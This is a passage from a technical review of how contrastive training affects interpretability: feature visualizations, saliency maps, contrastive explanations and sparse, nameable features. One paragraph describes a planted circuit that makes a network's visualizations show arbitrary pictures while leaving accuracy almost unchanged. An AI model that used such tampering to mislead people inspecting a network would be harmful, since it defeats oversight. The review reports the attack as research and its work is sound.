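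The score of 80 per cent makes the units look easier to understand than they are, because the two photographs in each question came from the extremes of the unit's activation. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme photographs for the ordinary ResNet-50 and the CLIP version. Even a slightly harder test made people much less accurate with natural examples and close to chance with synthetic ones. The researchers did not run the harder test on the robust network, so it is unclear whether its advantage would remain.

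Synthetic images also call for caution more generally, because a network can be altered to make them misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built a small circuit that makes a unit's visualization show any chosen picture. A classifier in the circuit distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. The circuit passes on the original unit's response to photographs, for example to feathers, but substitutes a different unit's response when the input is synthetic, so the visualization shows a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. Adding such circuits to the whole last layer of a network lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

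Nobody is likely to tamper with most networks in this way, but Geirhos and colleagues found a related problem in unmodified networks. Synthetic images and photographs of the same class activated largely different units as they passed through the network. A clear visualization may therefore show how a unit responds to synthetic images without explaining how it responds to photographs. For the robust ResNet-50, the results with human participants are better evidence than the clarity of its visualizations.

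The human test also relies on features corresponding to single units, which superposition makes less likely. If adversarial training mainly makes the directions inside a network easier to separate, a test of single units could miss most of the benefit. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to find such directions in robust networks, but they measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations, not whether people could predict what activates each direction.

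## Contrastive losses and saliency maps

Contrastive training shapes a network's hidden representation and doesn't use class scores, so it affects saliency maps as indirectly as adversarial training does. The clearest evidence comes from contrastive training with class labels, which researchers can compare directly with ordinary classifier training.

### Positives from the same class

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, adapted the SimCLR loss to labelled images. In SimCLR, a photograph of a second boxer counts as a negative for the first. In the supervised contrastive loss, every image in the batch that shares the anchor's label is a positive. If $P$ is the set of positives, $A$ is the set of all images in the batch except the anchor, and $s_a$ is the similarity between the anchor and image $a$, the loss for one anchor is

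$$\ell = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{\exp(s_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A}\exp(s_a/\tau)}$$

Suppose the anchor is a crop of the dog-and-cat photograph, labelled "boxer". Its positives are another crop of the same photograph, with similarity 0.8, and a picture of a different boxer, with similarity 0.4. The negatives are the wolf (0.2) and the beach (−0.2). With $\tau=0.5$, the positives have shares of 0.53 and 0.24, and the loss is the average of $-\ln 0.53$ and $-\ln 0.24$, or about 1.03. The loss cannot fall below $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ when there are two positives.

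The derivatives show that training mainly raises the similarity to the other boxer (0.52) and lowers the similarity to the wolf (0.32). It hardly changes the similarity to the second crop, which is already high. The network therefore has to find properties that different boxers share, and the colours of one photograph are no longer enough.

Khosla and colleagues also tried averaging over the positives inside the logarithm. In the example, that version would pull the second crop towards the anchor more than twice as strongly as the other boxer. A ResNet-50 trained with it reached 67.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.7 per cent for the version above.

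The triplet loss is an older alternative that compares the anchor's vector $z$ with one positive and one negative at a time:

$$\ell=\max\big\{0,\;\|z-z_+\|_2^2-\|z-z_-\|_2^2+m\big\}$$

The triplet loss is zero when the negative's squared distance from the anchor exceeds the positive's by at least the margin $m$. If the squared distance is 0.4 for the positive and 0.6 for the negative, and the margin is 0.3, the loss is 0.1. Very distant negatives contribute no gradient, so training depends heavily on which negatives are chosen.

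### Drawing a map without class outputs

Arrighi and colleagues added a linear classifier to the frozen network, as in SimCLR, to get class scores (logits). Grad-CAM can then follow the gradient from a logit back into the network.

The resulting map has a simple form. In a ResNet, each entry of the representation is the average of one grid $A^l$ over its $Z$ cells, and the classifier multiplies that entry by a weight $w_{cl}$ for class $c$. The derivative of the logit with respect to every cell of the grid is then $w_{cl}/Z$, so

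$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac1Z\sum_l w_{cl}A^l\Big)$$

Contrastive training determines the grids, and the classifier added afterwards determines how the map combines them. The map explains the network and classifier together, not the network's original output, which is the similarity between two images.

Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2022), in *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning*, explained that similarity directly. One simple method covers a patch of one image and records how far the similarity falls. If both images show the same dog, covering its face in one may make little difference, because the rest of the dog still matches. Sammani and colleagues therefore covered random patches in both images at once. The resulting pair of maps shows why the two images match and requires no classifier, but it does not explain why a classifier chose "boxer".

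### Three losses compared

Arrighi and colleagues compared ordinary cross-entropy training with the supervised contrastive and triplet losses. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50, a collection of 66,865 photographs in 50 classes with outlines of the objects. They trained each combination of loss and dataset with five random seeds.

The table shows the results for Grad-CAM. Stability is the similarity between the maps for an image before and after adding faint random noise to it. Class overlap is the similarity between the maps for the predicted class and another class chosen at random, so lower is better. Both use a standard measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical maps. Spread is the entropy of the map, which is lower for more compact maps.

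| Measure | ImageNet-S50: ordinary | Supervised contrastive | Triplet | CIFAR10: ordinary | Supervised contrastive | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.2 | 85.9 | 82.6 | 95.3 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| Pixel flipping (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Stability | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Class overlap | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
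| Spread | 10.20 | 9.70 | 10.07 | 6.81 | 6.39 | 6.71 |
| Highest point on the object | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.67 | – | – | – |
| Share of the map on the object | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.55 | – | – | – |

The supervised contrastive loss gave the best pixel-flipping scores and the most compact maps on both data sets. On ImageNet-S50 it also made the maps much more stable, but it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and made the maps for different classes more alike. The triplet loss helped somewhat on CIFAR10 but hardly at all on ImageNet-S50, where its pixel-flipping score was slightly worse than that of ordinary training. Contrastive losses therefore do not guarantee better maps.

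The results for agreement with the object outlines were inconclusive. Grad-CAM's highest point fell on the object about equally often after ordinary and supervised contrastive training. Arrighi and colleagues also tested Eigen-CAM, which shows the main pattern of variation across the grids and uses neither the gradient nor the classifier. Its highest point fell on the object slightly less often after contrastive training (0.80) than after ordinary training (0.83). They considered these scores too noisy to rank the methods, yet in their closing paragraph they list agreement with outlines among the main gains. The spread they report, such as ±0.37 for an average of 0.84, is the spread across images that any yes-or-no score with that average would have, so it does not show how much the result varies between training runs.

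The pixel-flipping result is clearer, but it depends on how each network reacts to damaged images. Contrastively trained networks are better at detecting unfamiliar images, so Arrighi and colleagues do not take the result to mean that the maps of ordinary networks are less faithful. If a contrastive network's score drops as soon as an image looks damaged, whichever pixels the experimenter removes, any map will do well on this test.

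The results for Eigen-CAM are compatible with this. Its pixel-flipping score improved from 0.18 to 0.13 on ImageNet-S50 and from 0.36 to 0.26 on CIFAR10, almost as much as Grad-CAM's, although Eigen-CAM does not trace the decision. Contrastive training may also have concentrated the network's activity on the parts of the image it needs, which would improve both kinds of map. Removing pixels in random order would help to distinguish these explanations, but the comparison did not include this baseline. The score is also defined inconsistently. The formula gives the area under the *drop* in the class score, for which larger would be better, while the text describes the area under the class score itself and treats smaller values as better.

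The training conditions differed in more than the loss. For ordinary training on ImageNet-S50, Arrighi and colleagues only cropped and mirrored the images. For the supervised contrastive loss, they also distorted colours, removed colour from some images and blurred others. A network that has learned to ignore such changes may well have saliency maps that change less when faint noise is added, whatever its loss. On CIFAR10, the contrastive networks also trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data), while the ordinary ones trained for 200. An ordinary network with the same image alterations and training time would be a fairer baseline.

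### Contrast between saliency maps

A contrastive loss can also compare the saliency maps themselves. Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, started from the principle that a map should move with the image. If mirroring a photograph moves the dog from left to right, the bright area of the map should move too. Their method, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, works as follows:

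1. Draw the Grad-CAM map of an image for its predicted class, and then mirror, crop or rescale the map. This is the anchor.
2. Alter the image itself in the same way and draw its map for the same class. This is the positive.
3. Use the maps of the other images in the batch, each altered at random, as the negatives.

The loss has the same form as InfoNCE but uses the cosine similarity between saliency maps instead of the similarity between representations. The total training loss is the sum of this loss and the ordinary classification loss.

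The negatives are essential because a map that is equally bright everywhere stays the same under any mirroring or cropping, so with only positives the network could minimise the loss by spreading its maps over the whole image. When Pillai and colleagues removed the negatives, only 39.8 per cent of the map fell inside the box around the object, compared with 71.8 per cent with the negatives and 54.8 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With negatives, uniform maps no longer minimise the loss, because the positive is no more similar to the anchor than the negatives are. In a batch of 32 images, they would give a loss of $\ln 32\approx3.47$. On test images, the loss was 3.15 for the ordinary network and 2.64 for the network trained with the contrastive loss.

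Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1 to 74.6 per cent. On a dataset of 200 kinds of birds, accuracy rose from 80.1 to 81.5 per cent, and the share of the map inside the box rose from 63.7 to 71.1 per cent. Pillai and colleagues suggested that the negatives make the network focus more on distinctive parts of each image, which helps when the classes look alike.

These box scores measure plausibility. For evidence about behaviour, Pillai and colleagues report that the insertion score rose from 0.486 to 0.522, a modest gain that may partly reflect a change in the network's confidence. They also drew maps with a different explanation method, Contrastive Top-down Attention. The share of the map inside the box was 74.8 per cent for the ordinary network and 75.5 per cent for the contrastively trained one. That gain is less than one point, compared with 17 points for Grad-CAM. If contrastive training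 had made the network rely much more on the object, the second method would probably have shown a larger gain, although its scores were already high. Much of the Grad-CAM gain may therefore reflect a change only in the Grad-CAM maps, and not in what the network relies on.

Pillai and colleagues assumed that Grad-CAM maps show what influences a network's prediction, and they describe their network as tuned to a given explanation method. Their loss cannot test that assumption. If every dog in the data wore a differently shaped collar that had no influence on the prediction, a map that marked the collar would still satisfy the loss, because it would move with the image and differ from the other maps. In one of their own failure examples, for the class "dogsled", the ordinary network's map covered the sled, while the map from the network trained with their loss covered a dog.

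### Masked images as positives and negatives

*ExCon* (Zhang, Jang and colleagues, 2021) uses saliency maps to make new training images. It blanks out the parts of an image that score below 0.5 on its Grad-CAM map and has the network classify what remains. If the network still predicts the correct class, ExCon adds the masked image to the batch as another positive for that class. Otherwise, it discards the masked image and uses an ordinary altered copy. A variant, ExConB, keeps the misclassified image as a negative for every anchor.

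For example, if the map for a boxer covers its head and the network predicts "boxer" from the head alone, the loss pulls the representation of the head towards those of other boxers. If the map covers only the grass and the network predicts "lawnmower" from it, ExConB pushes the representation of the grass away from all anchors, including the boxers.

The maps require class scores throughout training, so Zhang and colleagues trained the network and the linear classifier alternately in each epoch. They also applied this schedule to the plain supervised contrastive loss, to separate the schedule's effect from that of the masked images. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 networks after 200 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The last two columns show the average drop in class probability when the network was given only the highest-scoring pixels. A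 smaller drop is better, and a rise counts as zero.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Drop with 45% of pixels kept (%) | Drop with 15% kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive, classifier trained afterwards | 55.0 | 67.7 | 87.9 |
| Supervised contrastive, alternating | 55.4 | 68.2 | 85.3 |
| ExCon | 57.8 | 49.8 | 77.5 |
| ExConB | 58.5 | 39.1 | 68.5 |

The schedule made little difference, so the masked images account for most of the gain in accuracy. With 45 per cent of the pixels kept, the drop on CIFAR-100 was more than 90 per cent for the plain loss and about 30 per cent for both versions of ExCon.

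The smaller drops are weak evidence that the maps are more faithful, because the test uses the same kind of masked image that ExCon uses in training. Testing both networks with random masks of the same size would show how much of the difference comes from familiarity with masked images. Like SCAAT, ExCon also changes the network to suit its maps.

### Why this class rather than that one

A contrastive loss compares images with one another, whereas a contrastive explanation compares two possible outputs for the same image. Philosophers call the actual outcome the fact and the alternative the foil. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of Elmo, who drank water because he was thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea.

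Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, turned this into a calculation for text classifiers. The last layer multiplies the representation $h$ by a list of weights for each class. Only the difference between two lists matters for the choice between their classes, so they define the direction $u=w_{\text{fact}}-w_{\text{foil}}$ and keep only the part of $h$ that lies along it:

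$$h_{\text{contrast}}=\frac{u\,u^\top}{u^\top u}\,h$$

Suppose a classifier of biographies uses two numbers, one for medical vocabulary and one for words about teeth. For one dentist's biography, $h=(2,1)$. The weights are $(3,2)$ for "dentist", $(3,0)$ for "surgeon" and $(0,0)$ for "accountant". With "surgeon" as the foil, $u=(0,2)$ and the projection is $(0,1)$. The number for medical vocabulary becomes zero because it supports both professions equally. With "accountant" as the foil, $u=(3,2)$ and the projection is about $(1.85, 1.23)$, so both numbers contribute. In both cases, the projection leaves the difference between the two logits unchanged.

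Jacovi and colleagues find which parts of the input matter for the choice between the fact and the foil by removing a group of words, or a concept such as gender, and recomputing the probabilities. They measure the change in the fact's share of the two probabilities, $p_{\text{fact}}/(p_{\text{fact}}+p_{\text{foil}})$. To check the method, they trained a model on texts with planted words that distinguished the classes, and the method found those words.

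They applied it to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, which they had trained to recognise 27 professions from biographies. Removing the concept of gender had the largest effect, 0.804, on the choice of "paralegal" over "attorney". In the data, 9 per cent of paralegals and 62 per cent of attorneys were men. An explanation of "paralegal" alone could show that the model uses gender, but not that it does so mainly to rule out "attorney".

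The method removes only the linear traces of a concept from the last layer, so a result of zero does not show that earlier layers made no use of the concept. It also requires the user to choose one foil. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) extended contrastive explanation to next-word prediction, where the number of possible foils is very large. It uses gradients because erasing parts of a long text for so many foils can take too much computation.

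For images, *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) feeds gradients that represent the difference between two classes into Grad-CAM. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, replaced the map with a list of concepts. They took activations from a late layer of an ImageNet classifier and used a method called non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate them as sums of ten recurring patterns for each class. Example crops from photographs show what each pattern responds to. They then divided the difference between two logits among the patterns with Integrated Gradients. If the rest of the network is linear, the score of pattern $i$ is

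$$c_i\,(w_{\text{fact}}-w_{\text{foil}})^\top v_i$$

where $c_i$ is the strength of the pattern in the image and $v_i$ is its direction. This is the same difference of weights that Jacovi and colleagues used. A positive score supports the fact, and a negative score supports the foil.

The network often confused beagles with English foxhounds. In this comparison, one pattern from the list for beagles had a strongly negative score, which means it favoured "foxhound". Another pattern was very important for "beagle" in general but much less so for this choice. Several patterns raised both logits, so their effects mostly cancelled out. Beagles and Rhodesian ridgebacks were easier to tell apart, and more of the patterns clearly favoured "beagle".

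Visser and colleagues tested the scores on 202 pairs of classes by removing the two highest-ranked patterns from the activations. This changed the difference between the logits more than removing two random patterns did. It also had a larger effect than removing patterns chosen by an ordinary importance ranking, especially for patterns that supported the foil. The result is evidence about the network's behaviour, but it follows partly from how the scores are defined. With a linear final layer, deleting a pattern from the reconstructed activation changes the difference between the logits by exactly that pattern's score. The reconstruction also loses information, and Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact sizes of the scores.

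A contrastive explanation can still be long. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) compared photographs of teapots with the most similar photographs of vases and listed the concepts found in only one of the two. The median list had about 17 entries when drawn from the most relevant concepts and about 100 when drawn from the least relevant.

### Why contrastive training does not supply the comparison

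During contrastive training, the loss pushes the representation of a boxer dog away from those of wolves, lorries and beaches at the same time. This may separate the classes well, but it doesn't identify which property separates any particular pair. It also doesn't specify a foil, the alternative to compare against, when someone later asks about a prediction.

A map for a single class still includes evidence that the class shares with others, whichever loss trained the network. As with any pair of logits, taking the difference removes the shared part. For "boxer" and "bulldog", the Grad-CAM map of the difference is

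$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac1Z\sum_l (w_{\text{boxer},l}-w_{\text{bulldog},l})\,A^l\Big)$$

The weights come from the linear classifier, so the formula works equally well for an ordinary network. Jacovi and colleagues and Visser and colleagues explained models that had no special contrastive training. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) notes that starting the gradient from the class probability instead of the logit also requires no retraining and gives a weighted comparison with all the other classes.

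On ImageNet-S50, Arrighi and colleagues found that the saliency maps for different classes became more alike after supervised contrastive training. The network may still distinguish the classes just as well. If its activity is concentrated on the object, the maps for most classes will highlight it, and the distinguishing evidence may lie in small differences between the maps. Contrastive training might make those differences easier to read, but Arrighi and colleagues compared only single-class maps, so their results don't show whether it does.

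## Contrastive losses that yield separate, nameable features

Contrastive training could also make a network easier to explain by making each unit of its representation represent one property that a person can name. The ordinary contrastive loss does not do this, because it compares whole vectors regardless of what their individual entries mean. Several methods therefore change the loss or the vectors it compares.

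### Why a single unit need not mean anything

The loss in SimCLR depends on the representations only through the similarities between pairs of them. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, point out, rotating every representation in the same way therefore leaves the loss unchanged. For any two representations $z$ and $z'$ and any rotation matrix $R$,

$$(Rz)^\top(Rz') = z^\top R^\top R\,z' = z^\top z'$$

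Suppose a network has two units, one for striped fur and one for a blunt muzzle. A tiger cat has the representation $(1,0)$ and a boxer has $(0,1)$, so their similarity is zero. Rotating both by 45° gives $(0.71, 0.71)$ for the cat and $(-0.71, 0.71)$ for the dog. Both vectors still have length 1, and their similarity is still $-0.5+0.5=0$. But the second unit now responds equally to both animals, while the first is positive for the cat and negative for the dog. Anyone who tried to name the second unit from the images that activate it most would find both cats and dogs.

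So even without superposition, the loss does not favour using separate units for striped fur and blunt muzzles. In a SimCLR network trained on CIFAR10, Wang and colleagues found individual units that responded most strongly to images from unrelated classes, such as deer and aeroplanes.

The argument applies to $z$, the vector that the loss compares. The hidden representation $h$ below it may have preferred directions for other reasons, such as the ReLUs inside the network.

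### Removing the negative values

Non-negative Contrastive Learning applies a ReLU to $z$ before computing the loss and changes nothing else. In the example, this rules out the 45° rotation, because the boxer's vector would then have a negative entry. The two units could still be swapped, but each would still have a single meaning.

The constraint also makes the representations sparse. In an ordinary network, two unrelated images can have a similarity of zero because positive and negative products cancel, like the $-0.5$ and $+0.5$ above. Products of non-negative numbers cannot cancel, so the similarity is zero only if no unit is active for both images.

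Wang and colleagues showed that the method is equivalent to non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique that Visser and colleagues used to extract concepts from activations. Their proof uses the spectral contrastive loss, a relative of InfoNCE:

$$\ell = -2\,\mathbb E\big[z^\top z_+\big]+\mathbb E\big[(z^\top z_-)^2\big]$$

Here $z_+$ belongs to a positive and $z_-$ to a negative. Let $P(x,x')$ be the probability that two altered images $x$ and $x'$ form a positive pair, and $P(x)$ the probability of drawing $x$. Put the numbers $P(x,x')/\sqrt{P(x)P(x')}$ in a table $A$, and let $F$ be the matrix whose row for image $x$ is $\sqrt{P(x)}\,z(x)$. Then

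$$\|A-FF^\top\|^2=\|A\|^2-2\sum_{x,x'}P(x,x')\,z^\top z'+\sum_{x,x'}P(x)P(x')\,(z^\top z')^2$$

The last two terms are the loss, and the first does not depend on the network. Minimizing the loss therefore means finding a non-negative matrix $F$ that reproduces the table of pairs as closely as possible.

For example, if two photographs have two equally likely crops each, the entries of $A$ are 0.5 for crops of the same photograph and 0 for crops of different ones. With two units, the exact non-negative solution gives both crops of one photograph the vector $(\sqrt2,0)$ and both crops of the other $(0,\sqrt2)$. Without the non-negativity constraint, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ would fit $A$ equally well.

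Wang and colleagues proved that the solution is unique, apart from the order of the units, under these conditions:

- The images belong to latent classes, hidden categories that may be finer than the labels, such as breeds of dog. The two images in a positive pair are independent draws from the same latent class.
- Every latent class has at least one image that belongs to it alone.
- The network has as many active units as there are latent classes.

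The value of each unit is then proportional to the probability that the image belongs to one particular latent class. Images that belong to only one class fix the axes. If every image had some of both properties, so that all the vectors in the two-unit example lay between 20° and 70° from the first axis, the network could rotate them by 10° and they would still be non-negative.

The theorem does not guarantee that the latent classes will be nameable. The classes depend on how the experimenter makes the pairs, and the framework even allows each photograph to be its own class. A network with far fewer units than photographs has to group the photographs, but not necessarily in a way that a person would recognise.

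The table shows results for ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. Unique information, multiplied by 100, measures how much a unit reveals about an image that the other units do not. The accuracies are for a linear classifier trained on the entries of $z$.

| Measure | SimCLR | Non-negative version |
|---|---|---|
| Unique information, best unit | 0.88 | 7.43 |
| Unique information, average of best 100 units | 0.69 | 3.87 |
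| Unique information, average of all units | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy, all 2,048 units | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy, 512 units with highest average activation | 66.5% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy, 512 random units | 66.2% | 64.3% |

The average over all units hardly changed, so the constraint concentrated unique information in some units without increasing the total. This is consistent with the accuracies, because a quarter of the units in the non-negative network could match the accuracy of all of them only if they were the right ones, while almost any quarter could in the ordinary network.

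About 90 per cent of the non-negative entries were zero for a typical image. Wang and colleagues also found higher class consistency than in the ordinary network. Class consistency is the share of images activating a unit that belong to the most common class among them. It is a narrow test of whether a unit has a clear meaning, because a unit that responded to striped fur in equal numbers of tigers, zebras and tabby cats would score only a third, even though a person could immediately name the feature.

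The nameable units are in $z$, which experimenters normally discard after training. A linear classifier on $h$ reached 69.4 per cent with the non-negative method and 68.7 per cent with SimCLR. The constraint thus does not reduce accuracy, but it does not apply directly to $h$, the representation that gives the highest accuracy.

Making the units uncorrelated cannot replace making them non-negative. *C-SENN* (Sawada and Namamura, 2022) builds a driving-scene classifier with 21 "concept" units $c(x)$. It scores each driving action with a weighted sum $\theta(x)^\top c(x)$, where a second network computes the weights for each image. Training combines the supervised contrastive loss with Barlow Twins, which compares the units' responses to an image and to an altered copy, and penalises correlations between different units. In the earlier example of the cat and the dog, the product of the two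 units averages zero both before and after the rotation, so a correlation penalty cannot determine the axes either.

The contrastive losses raised the average F1 score for four driving actions from 0.539 to 0.618, slightly above the 0.610 of a network trained on human concept labels. The evidence that people can interpret the units is weaker, consisting of example Grad-CAM maps in which one unit highlighted the right-hand sides of objects and another the lower parts. The units correlated little with the 21 human labels, such as "green light". Sawada and Nakamura suggest that such units could lead to new insights, but the units may also have no convenient name.

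### Thousands of units for images and captions

*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the non-negative constraint to CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. It adds a ReLU to CLIP's final layer and widens the layer from 768 entries to 55,296.

They first tried the changes separately on a small model trained with 15 million image-caption pairs. Adding only the ReLU lowered accuracy, and widening the layer helped only when the ReLU was present. The need for width makes sense because unrelated non-negative vectors must share few active entries, so a layer with 768 entries soon runs out of room for them. An ordinary layer can store many more directions in the same space by letting them overlap slightly.

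An $\ell_1$ penalty and a rule that keeps only the 512 largest entries enforce sparsity more directly than the ReLU, but both gave much lower accuracy. Qin and colleagues think this is because these methods made the representation sparse from the start of training, while the ReLU lets sparsity develop gradually. They could also control sparsity through the temperature $\tau$ of the loss. A higher minimum temperature left fewer entries active, which they could not fully explain, but setting the minimum too high reduced accuracy.

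They then trained large models on 2.2 billion pairs. The table compares these models with an earlier sparse autoencoder from the Prisma toolkit, trained on the activations of a finished CLIP model. Clarity, explained below, is 0.485 for ImageNet photographs chosen without regard to any feature.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average of six test sets (%) | Correct caption ranked first (%) | Clarity |
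|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP | 68.8 | 57.5 | – | – |
| Small CLIP, autoencoder added afterwards | 67.5 | 56.6 | – | 0.519 |
| Large CLIP | 78.0 | 75.1 | 62.7 | – |
| Large Sparse CLIP | 77.1 | 75.6 | 59.9 | 0.549 |
| Large Sparse CLIP, sparser version | 77.0 | 75.1 | 57.0 | 0.559 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that a model can become more interpretable without losing performance. Their average classification results support this, but the sparse models were clearly worse at matching photographs with captions. They suspect that this is because sparse representations concentrate on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things. On ImageNet, Sparse CLIP lost 0.9 points and the autoencoder lost 1.3, but this difference is small and the methods were tested on networks of different sizes. Qin and colleagues also leave open whether some of the gains come from the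 wide layer's extra parameters, which made the image network 14 per cent larger.

Most Sparse CLIP features respond to both images and text, which makes them easier to name. An experimenter can run a list of 98,619 words through the text network and name a feature after the words that activate it most. The "British" feature, for example, responded to pictures of British currency, buildings and food, and to the names of cities. In earlier work, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP and found that most features responded to only images or only text.

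A feature's name can change during training. At different stages, the strongest words for one feature were "goatee", "Ryan Gosling" and finally "David Beckham". Another feature first responded to red fruits and animals, then narrowed to rose hips, and finally detected dog roses while still responding to the hips. These examples make it plausible that the features have meanings, but they don't show how many of the 55,296 features have a name that a person would accept.

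### Neighbouring words as positives

Language models offer another source of pairs. They process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produce a hidden representation for each one. Sparse autoencoders trained on these representations often find features tied to particular tokens, such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a text's topic usually stays the same from one token to the next, while its grammar changes. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should be active throughout, while a feature for plural nouns should be active only at words such as "plants".

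An autoencoder already has sparse, non-negative features, so its axes are not free to rotate as they are in SimCLR. Here the contrastive loss has a different job, which is to influence what kind of property the features represent. Bhalla and colleagues reserve a fifth of the 16,000 or so features as "high-level" and minimise

$$\|h_t-\hat h_t^{\text{high}}\|^2+\|h_t-\hat h_t\|^2+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{contrast}}$$

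where $h_t$ is the model's representation of token $t$, $\hat h_t^{\text{high}}$ is its reconstruction from the high-level features alone, and $\hat h_t$ is the reconstruction from all of them. The low-level features therefore only have to supply what the others miss. The last term has the same form as InfoNCE and compares the high-level features of two tokens by their cosine similarity. Neighbouring tokens are positives, and tokens from the other texts in the batch are negatives. Without negatives, features that never changed would satisfy the loss.

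Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on two small language models, Pythia-160m and Gemma2-2b. They trained linear classifiers on the features of tokens from exam questions to predict each token's part of speech, the question it came from, and that question's subject. The temporal autoencoder was much better than the others at predicting the subject and the question, and almost as good at predicting the part of speech. The negative examples in the contrastive loss contributed to this accuracy. In Pythia, replacing that loss with a plain penalty on the distance between neighbouring tokens' features lowered accuracy by about 7 points for the subject and 10 for the question.

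The next table gives results for Gemma2-2b. The Matryoshka autoencoder has the same division into two groups but no contrastive loss, and BatchTopK is a standard design. The "jump" is a feature's largest change between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's own representation, averaged across features. A smaller jump means steadier features.

| Measure | Temporal | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
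|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Jump, high-level features | 0.10 | 0.15 | – |
| Jump, low-level features | 0.15 | 0.12 | – |
| Jump, all features | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Score for written descriptions | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

This autoencoder reconstructed its inputs almost as well as the others did. The contrastive loss hardly made the features steadier overall. It mainly sorted them into a steady group and a changeable group, which is useful for following the topic of a long text.

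The last row of the table shows whether the features are easier to describe. A language model describes each feature from examples, and a language-model judge uses the description to predict which other texts activate the feature. The contrastive loss did not improve the judge's score for Gemma, and for Pythia the temporal autoencoder scored slightly lower than the others (0.81 against 0.83 and 0.85). So features can be more useful for tracking a topic without having more accurate descriptions.

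Bhalla and colleagues also used the features to examine pairs of chatbot replies in which people had marked the less harmful one. Surprisingly, features for formal language and quotations were more active in the rejected replies. On inspection, the rejected replies were often long and complied with a harmful request, while the preferred ones were often short and irrelevant. A model trained on these choices might learn to prefer short answers. The features helped the researchers find this flaw in the data, which is useful even if the features don't explain any of the language model's decisions.

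### Isolating what a model knows about one person

A contrastive loss can also make an autoencoder focus on a subject chosen in advance. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) wanted to suppress what a language model had learned about particular invented authors without damaging its other knowledge. An ordinary autoencoder is poorly suited to this because training rewards it most for reconstructing whatever varies most. In one layer of a Qwen model, the three main directions of the background text had about 329 times as much energy (the variation that reconstruction rewards) as the three main directions left in the text about the invented authors.

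Zehavi and colleagues' method, SCALPEL, rewrites the facts about each author in many ways and treats tokens from these versions as positives. The negatives come from Wikipedia and from text about other authors that the model should remember. One group of features captures what all the texts share, and another captures what is specific to an author. Zehavi and colleagues measured selectivity as a feature's average activation on text about the author divided by its average on the background. For the five most selective features per author, mean selectivity was 1.9 with an ordinary autoencoder, 4.0 with a contrastive one and 24.5 with SCALPEL.

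Training directly rewards this separation, so the increase is expected. A more independent test subtracted the selected features from the model's activations whenever they appeared. This made the model less likely to answer correctly about the chosen authors, and it damaged the model's other abilities less than subtracting an ordinary autoencoder's features did. The results were competitive with methods that retrain the model. However, the method only filters out the information while the model is running, and the information remains in the weights.

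### Noisy labels

Separate features may also make classification more reliable, which would give developers another reason to use them. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained separate linear classifiers on frozen SimCLR features, non-negative contrastive features and sparse autoencoder features. With correct labels on ImageNet-100, the accuracies were nearly equal, at 66.8, 66.7 and 66.2 per cent. When 90 per cent of the training labels were changed at random, accuracy fell to 34.4 per cent for SimCLR, but only to 48.1 per cent for the non-negative features and 45.9 per cent for the autoencoder. The two sparser kinds of feature were also more robust to noise added to the images. These tests covered random errors, not alterations an adversary chooses to do the most damage.

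Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to monosemanticity and offer a small model as a partial explanation. They use it to compare a unit that stores one feature, $x_1$, with a unit that stores two in opposite directions, $x_1-x_2$, on the task of telling which feature is larger. The two-feature unit separates the classes better when the labels are correct, but the single-feature unit does better when at least a quarter of them are wrong.

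The experiments do not show that nameable units cause the gain. A linear classifier can undo any rotation of its inputs by rotating its weights, since $(Rw)^\top(Rz)=w^\top z$. Rotating the non-negative features would therefore make individual units hard to name without changing what a linear classifier could compute from them. The gain may come from something else that the methods change, such as how sparse the representations are. Training the same classifier on rotated copies of the features would be a simple test.

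Zhang and colleagues also looked at which features mattered after training with noisy labels. For boathouses, the class with the highest accuracy, the feature with the largest weight responded mostly to boathouses. For jeans, the class with the lowest accuracy, the feature with the largest weight responded to a mixture of classes. This is a correlation, and it could also arise because pictures of boathouses look more alike than pictures of jeans, which would make boathouses easier both to classify and to represent in one unit.

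### How researchers score interpretability

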